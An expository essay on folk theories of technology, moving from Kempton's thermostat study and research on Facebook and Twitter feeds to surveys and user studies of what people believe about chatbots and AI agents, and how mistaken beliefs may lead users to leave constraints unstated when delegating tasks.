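# Folk theories of AI agents and what users leave unspecified

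## Folk theories, AI agents and unstated constraints

A folk theory is an informal explanation that a person uses to predict and handle a system whose workings they cannot see. People hold folk theories about home heating, social media feeds and, more recently, AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a user's task, for example by editing files or sending mail. Users choose what to spell out when they give an agent a task, and that choice plausibly depends on what they think the agent already knows, can do and would never do. Researchers have described these theories and measured what agents do with incomplete instructions, but few have tested whether a mistaken theory leads people to leave out a limit.

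A user might give an agent access to their mail account and type "clear out my inbox". The user doesn't want any messages permanently deleted, replies sent in their name, or mail from their lawyer moved, but the request mentions none of this. A long-serving human assistant would probably respect all three constraints, and a new one might ask. What an agent does depends on the model, the software around it and whatever else it can read, and the user usually sees very little of that.

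### What counts as a folk theory

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, defined each word in "folk theory" separately. "Folk" means that members of a group share the theory and learned it from everyday experience or from one another. "Theory" means that it uses abstractions that apply to similar cases, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with institutionalized theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

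Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe the manner of explanation, whoever does the explaining. The word does not imply ignorance, and Lin points out that researchers and policymakers hold informal accounts of language models alongside their technical knowledge. "Just autocomplete" is one such account. Training does teach a model to predict the next piece of text, but people who give this account treat that one feature as a complete explanation.

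Researchers have not settled on a single definition of a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) collects four definitions used in human-computer interaction research. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on points such as whether a folk theory has to involve causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the closely related "intuitive theories" have gaps and distortions and resist competing theories, and that one person can hold two that contradict each other without noticing.

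A related term is "mental model", which Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe as a person's internal representation of how a designed system behaves. It need not match the machinery, since people can work a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics, but it must let them imagine what would happen if, for example, they turned the dial. Folk theories are broader and include ideas about what a system's builders want. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that their field often uses the two terms interchangeably, which makes it unclear what a given study has examined. For the question of what users leave unsaid, the difference matters less than the similarities. Both guide what a person does with a system, and both can be wrong.

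### A wrong theory that mostly works

A wrong folk theory is not always a problem, and Kempton's study of thermostats is the classic example. He chose thermostats because hardly anyone learns about them in school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day, so some theory must be guiding them. He drew on general interviews about energy use with 30 Michigan households, and on eight more detailed interviews, with 12 people, about comfort and thermostats.

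Kempton found two folk theories of how thermostats work. People who hold the feedback theory think the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room at the setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but not heat faster. Heating engineers consider this theory simplified but essentially correct. People who hold the valve theory think the dial controls how much heat flows, the way a tap controls water. An informant he calls Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal, which produces more power the further you push it.

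Two of the 12 people gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. Kempton also cites a Welsh study of 38 newly built houses, in which 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. He estimated from these results and a small survey of students that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but this is a rough estimate based on little data.

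The valve theory is wrong about how the device works, but it leads to good decisions surprisingly often. People who hold it turn the heat up when the weather gets colder, which is right in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. They also believe that a lower setting burns less fuel, which is true, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory and wrongly insisted that turning the heat down saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm everything up again. Kempton even worried that converting everybody to the feedback theory might use more energy than it saved. His comparison slightly favours the valve theory, though, because he credits it with the useful habit of setting the dial high for a while after coming in from the cold, which is also compatible with the feedback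 theory.

The valve theory does only modest harm. People who hold it adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down.

Bill thought that a high setting would heat the house faster, but he sometimes avoided one because it felt sinful, and then he behaved just like someone with the correct theory. His parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, which should have troubled him, but he put it down to a more sophisticated device. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had probably gone back to his old way of using the thermostat.

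The study is also limited because nobody had interviewed the people whose thermostat use it analyzed. Kempton had automatic recordings of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey, and one house showed the constant adjusting that a valve theorist would do. He inferred the occupants' theory from this pattern, but acknowledged that a couple quarrelling over the temperature could also produce it.

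A wrong theory of a thermostat does little harm, partly because the mistakes are small and partly because a person can feel the result and turn the dial again. A wrong theory of a system that acts in the world can do more harm. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), on drivers of semi-autonomous cars, contrasts folk theories of recommendation algorithms, where relatively little is at stake, with theories of a car's software, where safety is at stake. For AI agents, Sanchez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files for the version-control program Git to leave out. If the belief is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. As in the inbox example, the user takes no precaution because they think none is needed.

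### Asking a question and delegating an action

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use and decides how to get what the user wants. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks what happened and changes course if necessary. It keeps going in this way until it has finished or has to consult the user. In the post's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as too high. The agent does not have the spending cap, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

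When people use a chatbot, they carry out the task themselves. Someone who asks how to clear out an inbox gets a list of suggestions, reads "delete everything older than a year", remembers the emails from the lawyer and skips that step. They don't have to state the constraint because they apply it themselves. If they delegate the job to an agent, it will act without any constraint that it cannot find or infer.

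*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel. The agent calls the tool that sends money and pays Daniel instead. If a chatbot made the same mistake in a draft, the user would only have to correct a word.

The model reaches the mail account through the harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for matters such as where the agent keeps its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. The term is used in different ways. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) aims to define it because earlier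 surveys had listed the parts without establishing what makes them a unit. *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails alone.

Harnesses matter here because a limit on an agent can be set in several places. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes sandboxing, which sets a boundary that the software can enforce, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. If the user's settings require approval for every outgoing message, an unwanted reply stops at the approval prompt, even if the user never mentioned replies. An instruction typed into the conversation works only if the model can still read it and acts on it. When a session grows too long for the model to read whole, a process called compaction summarises its earlier parts. According to Anthropic's glossary,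 instructions given only in conversation may not survive compaction, but the main file of standing instructions does.

Lin points out that one base model can support very different systems, depending on how developers wrap and deploy it. The request "clear out my inbox" may therefore be harmless in one product but do damage in another that uses the same model. A user's theory of "the AI" can also become wrong within a month as the tool changes.

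### Goal, context and constraint

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents, split what a user needs to convey into three parts. The goal is the result that the user wants. The context is the information needed to produce it. The constraints are what the agent may not do, or must preserve, on the way. Any of these can be missing, meaning absent from the request, or ambiguous, meaning present but open to several readings. The inbox task could go wrong in all six ways:

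| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out my inbox", which could mean archiving, filing or deleting | "Here is my inbox", with no task |
| Context | "Keep what the lawyer sent", when two lawyers write to the user | "Keep what my lawyer sent", with no name or address to be found |
| Constraint | "Don't delete anything important" | No mention of deletion at all |

The bottom row matters most for what follows. An agent can at least notice an ambiguous constraint. From the word "important", it can infer that some messages are off limits and ask which ones. But if the constraint is missing, nothing in the request shows that there is one.

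The split also means judging an agent's work separately on completion, whether it did the task, and compliance, whether it kept the constraints. An agent that empties the inbox by permanently deleting everything has completed the task but violated a constraint. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, unclear constraints hurt compliance far more than completion. They score agents against the full list of constraints, including any that the user's request left out, so an agent can violate a constraint without disobeying the user. Users can also feel uneasy about a good result, a reaction called delegation regret. For example, the agent might also cancel 40 newsletters that the user never read. The user is glad to be rid of them but would not have authorised the cancellations.

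An underspecified request does not settle which actions the user wants, even with the available context. She and her colleagues stress that the same sentence can be underspecified in one context and clear in another. Their example is a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just letting the user know. A standing instruction to "never delete mail, only archive it" would make "clear out my inbox" much less ambiguous. Where the context does not help, the agent can ask a clarifying question, requesting information or permission from the user before it acts. Anthropic notes that agents can fill many gaps by looking things up, while other gaps concern preferences that only the user can settle. For example, an agent might find the lawyer's address in old mail but is less likely to learn there how the user feels about permanent deletion.

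### Which omissions matter

Not every omission is a fault, because competent speakers leave things out. The inbox user also did not say that the agent should not change the password or forward the mail to strangers. A complete list of such instructions would never end, and people do not talk that way. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, draws on two ideas from the study of language. The first is common ground, the understanding that speaker and listener share and that speakers build on. The second is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include a norm about how much to say. Explaining what the listener already understands can wrongly suggest that they might not understand it.

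What a speaker can safely leave out depends on the listener, so speakers rely on a partner model, which is their set of beliefs about what the other party in a dialogue can understand and do. People's beliefs about a colleague rest on years of dealing with people, while their beliefs about an agent may rest on a few sessions, experience with chatbots, or how their mail program has always behaved.

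An omission matters when the available context does not fill it and the agent could then do something the user would mind, especially something irreversible, such as permanent deletion. Not telling the agent to avoid answering in Latin doesn't matter, because the agent is very unlikely to do that. Only some of the omissions that matter involve folk theories. Huang and colleagues mention users who lack the time or knowledge to specify everything, and others will not have thought of the lawyer. An omission comes from a mistaken belief only if the user would have stated the limit had they known how the agent works.

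A researcher can't tell from the request alone whether a user left out a constraint because of a belief about the agent or because of haste. One user types "clear out my inbox" believing that the agent can only archive, while another types it in a hurry before a meeting. A notice in the interface that the agent can permanently delete mail might change the first user's request but not the second's. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to record both the beliefs and the requests of the same people, which Kempton could not do with the houses in New Jersey.

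## How people came to explain social media feeds

People see only part of the evidence about how a social media feed works, because they never see the posts it leaves out. Facebook's News Feed, which dates from 2006, selects from everything a user's friends and followed pages have posted. By September 2014, about 864 million people looked at it on an average day. Around that time, researchers in human-computer interaction began asking users how they thought the feed worked, and drew on Kempton's thermostat study to interpret the answers.

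### Users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They set quotas so the group roughly matched the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. To find out who already knew that the feed was filtered, without revealing it, they asked participants to imagine that a friend, Sarah, had shared a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They also asked whether participants had missed any posts they would have liked to see, and why.

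Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They thought the feed contained every post, and that they missed some because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The percentage is only a loose estimate. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the researchers recruited these participants through posters, emails and Facebook posts in one part of Illinois.

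Participants then used FeedVis, a program the researchers had built to show what the filter removed. One view showed everything a participant's friends had posted over the past week or less beside the posts that had reached the feed. Another sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared in the feed. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by the length of the full list.

Some of them had explained the missing posts with theories about their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post. One thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account, and the woman whose words gave the paper its title had decided that she and a friend weren't close.

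Participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feed used the site more actively than those who didn't. All 15 aware participants posted at least occasionally and had used at least one setting to adjust their feed. All seven participants who managed a page or group, where Facebook reports how many people each post reaches, knew about the filter. But it isn't clear whether the activity or the awareness came first, since people who know about a filter have a good reason to look for its settings. The aware and unaware participants did not differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had or how much Facebook hid from them.

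### Several theories at once

Researchers often claim that people hold several folk theories of feeds at once, borrow them from others, act on them, and revise them when something surprises them. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The participants in the 2015 study had speculated aloud about the algorithm while they explored FeedVis, and the researchers left those theories for later work. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, then reported ten theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. The news site Quartz, in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*, printed examples of each in the users' own words:

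| Theory | What decides whether a post appears |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | How much the user interacts with the person who posted it |
| Global popularity | How many people like it or comment on it |
| Format | Whether it is plain text or has a photo or video |
| Original content | Whether the person uploaded something new or shared someone else's post |
| Control panel | What the user has hidden before |
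| Narcissus | What the user and the poster have in common, such as a rugby club |
| Loud and quiet friends | How often the person posts, since frequent posters can bury everyone else |
| Fresh blood | How recently the two became friends |
| Eye of Providence | What an all-seeing Facebook has worked out about the user, such as their politics |
| Randomness | Chance |

Ten theories among 40 people show that people disagree, but each person could still hold just one. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence on whether one person holds several. It reports interviews with 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students at a Midwestern university, about whichever of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter they posted to most. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the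 cards to show how the platform determines who sees a post. Then the interviewer offered more cards, with factors from earlier research, and asked for a second arrangement.

All 28 participants built a model out of several pieces of information. One Instagram user thought the platform favours celebrities because they bring in money, rewards people who post after a long silence, and matches people who have checked in at the same places. These ideas are compatible but don't describe a single mechanism.

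A card exercise encourages people to build elaborate explanations. One participant tripled the number of factors after getting the second set of cards, yet estimated that they understood only 10 to 20 percent of how the feed works. The added factors could reflect a rich theory or a wish to oblige the interviewer.

The theories people voice without an interviewer are much less detailed. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one. Twitter did not make the change as described, but the report set off days of protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest. They coded 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

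Only 23% of the hand-coded tweets expressed any folk theory. About 69% of those theories were abstract, saying only that an algorithm would change the timeline in some unspecified way, end chronological order, or turn Twitter into Facebook. The other 31% named a criterion, such as popularity or what Twitter wanted people to see. The coders gave each tweet a single theory, so the data cannot show anyone holding two. DeVito and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture theories people work out as they talk, while tweets show the vaguer ones they use from day to day.

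French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors that described Facebook's feed or Twitter, then used a further sample of 1,547 to group the metaphors statistically into underlying theories. This method does not require people to describe a mechanism, and many users may not have one in mind.

### Where the theories come from

People learn about feeds mainly by using them. In the card-sorting study, 89% of participants drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with outside information, mostly from friends and the media. That leaves about three of the 28 who relied on outside sources alone. A smaller share used outside information in the 2015 study, where three of the 15 users who knew about the filter had learned of it from other people or the news.

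People can base their theories on subtle evidence from the platform. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because posts from people in the United States did not rank above those from friends at home. Another participant noticed a button for hiding similar content and concluded that content must affect the ranking.

People who pass on a theory may themselves have learned it from someone else. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments shaped the feed, but became confident only when a boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said so. Participants who relied only on the platform all scored above the group's average on a test of web skills, while those who relied only on other people all scored below it. The second group had only about three people, so this is weak evidence at best.

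The Twitter protesters had never used the new timeline, so their ideas about it came from a news report, each other's tweets and what they already believed about algorithms, including Facebook's.

Fan clubs for Chinese and Korean pop stars organise the spread of theories about how algorithms work. In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years with 43 "core fans" from 12 fan clubs in China and also interviewed 15 ordinary members. Core fans run clubs with more than 100,000 followers each. They work out how a platform ranks songs or topics, test their ideas and persuade other fans to act on them, for instance by repeatedly playing a video on mute. Ordinary members carry out the plan but have no say in the strategy, so they can act on a theory they neither formed nor checked.

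Some of these theories were evidently right. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon changed its ranking to exclude muted plays, which would have been pointless if muted plays had never counted. The Chinese platform Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list in December 2020, after repeated fan campaigns had pushed celebrities up the main one. Each change also made the fans' theory outdated. But the researchers chose experienced organisers of large fan clubs, so they were unlikely to include groups whose theories had not worked.

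### Acting on a theory

Individual users act on their theories too. One aware participant in the 2015 study stopped interacting with some friends so that their posts would disappear. Four tried to get their own posts into other people's feeds, for example by commenting on them. Eslami and colleagues also cite earlier reports of teenagers who added product names to their posts, believing that Facebook ranked commercial words higher, and of users who blocked new mothers to avoid baby pictures. Facebook showed more of these pictures because they were popular, not because the mothers posted unusually many.

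Two to six months after the interviews, the researchers emailed all 40 participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had started to influence what they saw. Thirteen had begun using feed settings for the first time, and ten had changed how they dealt with friends, with some "liking" more posts and others becoming choosier. These are self-reports from people who had spent one to three hours in a laboratory session about the filter, and there was no control group.

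But having a theory doesn't always lead to action. According to Quartz, when the researchers asked users how they would take control of their feeds, the answers drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel. Eight of the 40 users could think of no way to do it. Users can act on those two theories by interacting more or changing a setting, while a user who thinks Facebook picks posts at random has nothing to adjust.

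In the Twitter data, more specific theories went with more specific complaints. People who accused Twitter of chasing money, for example, tended to predict that it would show whatever suited the company. This is weak evidence that theories drive reactions, because the coders read the theory and the complaint from the same short text, which made some overlap almost inevitable. DeVito and colleagues also accept that people could have become angry first and found a theory to justify it afterwards.

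For some users, these decisions are risky. DeVito (2021), who studied LGBTQ+ users, describes a woman who had to rely on her folk theory to decide who should be able to see her posts. A mistake could lead to embarrassment, harassment or physical threats.

### Surprise and revision

The claim that surprise makes people revise their theories is the hardest to support. FeedVis surprised people and changed what they believed about their friends. More than half of the participants also came to appreciate the filter during the study, as they saw that many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between their friends that weren't relevant to them.

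The 2016 paper adds that users could develop theories quickly when an interface had "seams", visible hints about what the automation was doing. FeedVis showed which posts the filter had removed but not the rule behind it, so users still had to guess. Facebook did not disclose exactly how the feed worked, and nobody could check these guesses the way a heating engineer can check a theory of thermostats. Seams gave people more to theorise about, but the study doesn't show that their theories became more accurate. Later experiments on explaining algorithms to users address that question more directly.

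The researchers also prompted the surprise in these studies. The posts had been missing all along, and most users had seen nothing odd or had blamed their friends, much as Bill attributed the behavior of his parents' furnace to a more sophisticated device. A system can surprise people only if they notice it doing something unexpected, and a missing post is easy to overlook.

DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of their participants' theories to be malleable and 29% rigid, and could not classify the rest. They based these judgments on how confident people sounded, how they posted and how readily they rearranged their cards. One participant stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. Another rejected every new card and trusted only their own observations. People with rigid theories generally relied on what they had seen on the platform and took little input from others.

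Here too, the prompt came from a researcher with a stack of cards. The interviewers told participants that there were no wrong answers and that they had no accurate model to compare with, but adding a card in an interview is still very different from changing one's mind after the feed does something strange. The Twitter study can't show that kind of rethinking either, because it covers only a few days of reactions to a change that people had not experienced. Of the hand-coded tweets from those days, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

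### When people cannot tell what their actions did

Revising a theory is even harder when people can't connect what they did with what happened next. Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, argue that this disconnect can itself be distressing. They held seven design workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some self-diagnosed. Participants arranged their experiences with feeds on a board by how often each happened and how they felt about its effect on them. They then designed a platform they would rather use.

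The participants had cause-and-effect theories about their feeds, but they struggled to link their own actions, the changes in the feed and the effect on their mood. Milton and colleagues call this "entanglement". They build on a standard account from the design theorist Donald Norman, and entanglement involves both of the difficulties he describes: getting a device to do what you want, and working out what it has done.

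A feed combines a social network with a recommender system, so one action can have two meanings. A "like" shows a friend that the user is pleased for them, and it may also cause the algorithm to show more of the same. One of the Facebook users Quartz quoted dealt with this by "liking" things and then hiding them, which gave the 2016 paper its title. The workshop participants wanted platforms to consider the context of such actions and to let users say explicitly what they want.

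The workshops show how a small group of people explained their distress, but do not show how much of that distress was caused by social media feeds. The researchers recruited people with a mental illness, had no comparison group, and recorded the discussions only as paraphrased notes.

### From feeds to agents

AI agents largely let users say what they want, as the workshop participants wished to do, and this is a major difference between agents and feeds. Facebook users mostly had to steer the feed indirectly, by "liking", hiding or ignoring posts. Their theories therefore showed in their actions, which an interviewer could ask about. Someone who gives an agent access to their inbox can write "don't delete anything". Whether they think that is worth writing may depend on their theory of the agent, but an instruction they leave out, unlike a "like", leaves no trace.

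Another difference is that a feed user reacts to choices the platform has already made and can try something else tomorrow, while a person who delegates a task has to predict what the agent might do before it acts. The feed studies mostly asked people to explain results they had seen, and people who do that well are not necessarily good at prediction.

Theories borrowed from other users may also apply less well to agents than to feeds. Fans who pool their observations of Weibo are all studying the same trending list, but two people who use the same agent may have given it different permissions. When a friend says "it always asks before it deletes anything", that may be true only with the friend's settings. Agents, like chatbots, can also answer questions about themselves, which gives users a source of theories that no feed offered.

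Feed users with the wrong theory can often still find the posts they missed. Several participants in the 2015 study started visiting their friends' own pages, where the hidden posts were still available. However, someone using an agent to manage email may not discover that their theory was wrong until the emails are permanently gone.

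## What people believe about chatbots and AI agents

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. Forty-five percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% picked the "correct" answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. These figures come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the survey's public dataset.

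The survey covered the general public, and 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. Interviewees in other studies were regular chatbot users, people trying an agent for the first time, or programmers who work with agents every day. A theory common in one group may be rare in another.

### Where a chatbot's answers come from

Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to help much with the Searchlight question. Among regular users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost exactly the same as everyone else. Frequent users did better on a question about how AI learns to write, though. In the whole sample, 39% knew it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules.

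More people use chatbots now. About 30% of the Searchlight respondents used them at least sometimes, while Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults use them. But regular users did no better in 2025, so there is little reason to think wider use alone has corrected the database theory.

The "correct" answer is itself a simplification, and on its own it amounts to the "just autocomplete" theory. Lin explains that after a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its output. This second stage changes the model itself rather than adding a filter on top. The finished model still predicts text at every step, but a user can't infer from this whether the product built around it can send an email.

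The belief that chatbots get their answers from a database is less wrong for some products than for others. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people recruited from a London university use Copilot, the chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. All of them had used other chatbots or voice assistants. They most often described Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results, which is close to the truth, because Copilot runs a Bing search and the model writes its answer from the results. The interface also made the search visible, with messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho".

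A search-based chatbot still composes its answers and can get them wrong. When one participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, it cited a website with "thyme" in its address that teaches people how to talk to someone in distress.

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that the database theory leads people to trust chatbots too much. That's plausible, but the survey figures on what people think AI does can't show it. The Copilot sessions give some indirect support. Participants knew that chatbots make things up, yet most took a citation's presence as good enough evidence without opening it. They often said they would check an important answer with the same search engines they thought Copilot had used.

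A multiple-choice question also can't show whether people hold several theories at once, as the feed users did. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what to expect of it. People built these theories by working out what terms like "machine learning" must mean, by using chatbots, and by comparing chatbots with familiar objects. Li and colleagues conclude that the theories shape how people deal with chatbots, but focus groups mostly show what people say they do.

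Long-term users may hold more than one theory. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) finds that they switch between treating a model as a tool and treating it as something like a person, depending on which risk they are trying to reduce.

People may not think to ask a chatbot about itself. None of the 20 participants asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data.

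### Messages from outside

People also pick up ideas about AI from adverts, news stories and social media. One of the Copilot users had often looked up prompts online and learned there to tell ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert" before asking it to read a paper. Nobody mentioned using the vendors' guidance.

The best evidence that such messages change beliefs comes from an experiment by Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models predict the next word, one showed what they are useful for, and one presented them as companions that might connect with people. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to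 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference came from ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The video did not change ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, which stayed near the bottom of the scale. The effects are modest, and people gave their ratings soon after watching a video that told them what to think. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people nine months later, they found the same pattern.

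The second experiment also tested whether the videos changed how people used a chatbot's answers. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. The videos had little effect on how often people went along with Theta's answer, except that those who had watched the explanation of next-word prediction relied on Theta less when it contradicted itself. So a message can change what people say about a model's mind without much effect on how they use its answers.

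Another result from the first experiment may matter more for delegation. People who watched the videos about uses or next-word prediction were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Their average ratings were 5.39 and 5.15, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video. They weren't asked to write an instruction, so it isn't clear whether the extra confidence would have made them state more limits or fewer.

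People may also learn what an "agent" is from advertising. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) collected 102 products that companies market as AI agents. The companies promised three kinds of help: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and researching a question. The researchers did not require a product to act on its own, because they wanted to see how companies use the label. Someone who learns the term from a product that only makes recommendations could get the wrong idea about an agent that can spend money.

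### How an agent reads a request

Shome and colleagues then watched 31 people use two agents that can control a web browser, OpenAI's Operator and the general-purpose agent Manus. Most participants used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent before. In one-hour video calls, each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

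Many participants did not know what the agent would do in response to a prompt. Shome and colleagues call the result "prompt gambling": people hesitated to send a request because they feared the agent would do a lot of unnecessary work. Some wrote a long first prompt to keep the agent on track. Others believed they had to give it one step at a time, so they asked only for the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and they felt trapped.

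The one-step-at-a-time theory works well enough with a chatbot, which answers and then waits. It could also work with an agent that shows the user a plan before starting. But it failed with these two products, which could misread a prompt and then work for a long time on the wrong task.

Several participants thought the first prompt had to be perfect. This was only partly true, since users could take control of the computer mid-task, and Manus invited new messages while it worked. Some people missed the invitation, and others worried that a new message would erase its progress. However, corrections were sometimes slow. One participant said removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the seven other slides.

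Other participants found that the agent needed less instruction than they expected. One thought they had to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself. These participants at first expected the agent to follow instructions more or less literally, then came to see it as more like an administrative assistant. The second theory is better in some ways, but an assistant would know a good deal about the user that the agent may not.

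Experienced chatbot users also disagree about how long a prompt should be. Some of the Copilot users wrote as much as possible because they thought a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others split a request into short prompts because they believed Copilot misses details in long ones. Both beliefs could be true. When an answer disappointed them, participants often blamed their own wording.

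They also commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer later, provided that Copilot's sources had not changed. Lin's account of how models produce text explains why this belief is often wrong. The model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and the product's settings determine how it picks among them. If the product always picks the most likely one, repeating a question should give much the same answer, as long as the model and everything it reads stay the same. But many products pick partly at random, so an agent that cleared out an inbox sensibly last month may do it differently today, even if the user types the same words.

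### What it knows and remembers

The Copilot users often complained that it didn't know them well enough to make good recommendations. They contrasted it with TikTok, which learned their tastes from what they watched. With Copilot, they felt they had to put everything into the prompt. This theory is fairly safe, because people who think the system knows nothing about them have a reason to spell things out. It is less accurate when a product stores information about its users.

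Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, how such a memory works. They used ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. Zhang and colleagues describe four mental models, one of which is simply not knowing. People who admitted that they didn't know included an AI researcher who had never used the feature. The other three are all true of something:

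| Belief about memory | When it is true |
|---|---|
| It lasts for one conversation and then disappears | The product has no separate memory, or the user has turned it off |
| It adds what users say to the model's training data | The company keeps conversations and later trains a model on them; the model in use does not change as people talk to it |
| It picks out important points and stores them separately | The product has a feature like ChatGPT's, which extracts notes and adds them to later conversations |

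Lin makes the same distinctions in more general terms. A model has what it learned in training, what it can read in the current conversation, and whatever the product stores elsewhere. People go wrong by assuming that the AI remembers everything or nothing, when they should ask where a particular product keeps information and how it reuses it.

Users say these theories affect what they do. Some who thought that memory lasts for one conversation started a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction. That works if they are right, but the instruction may come back if the product has a separate memory. Two other interviewees saw memory as a way to say less. One liked leaving out definitions from earlier questions, and another expected that "sometimes I don't need to explicitly state what information I need". Both were talking about background information, so their comments don't show that people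 also leave out limits because they expect the system to remember them.

With agents, the same belief can be true at the start of a session and false by the end, because compaction can drop an early instruction. The user may see no sign of this.

### What it can do

Most of the public knows what a chatbot is for. In the Searchlight survey, 86% said chatbots write and answer questions with text. Four percent thought they manage spreadsheets, which is wrong for a chatbot but would be a reasonable description of an agent with access to someone's files.

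People have more trouble understanding a chatbot when it works with other services. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 American chatbot users to book a hotel in New York with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, stopping just before they submitted it. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew a diagram of where they thought their information went.

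Participants disagreed about Gemini's role. Four thought it took an active part in the booking and passed information to Google. Four saw it as an interface to Google, and another four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The remaining nine thought Gemini dealt directly with the hotel service, and they gave Google as a company no role. Wang and colleagues call this last theory the "agent" model, meaning only that the chatbot acts as a go-between.

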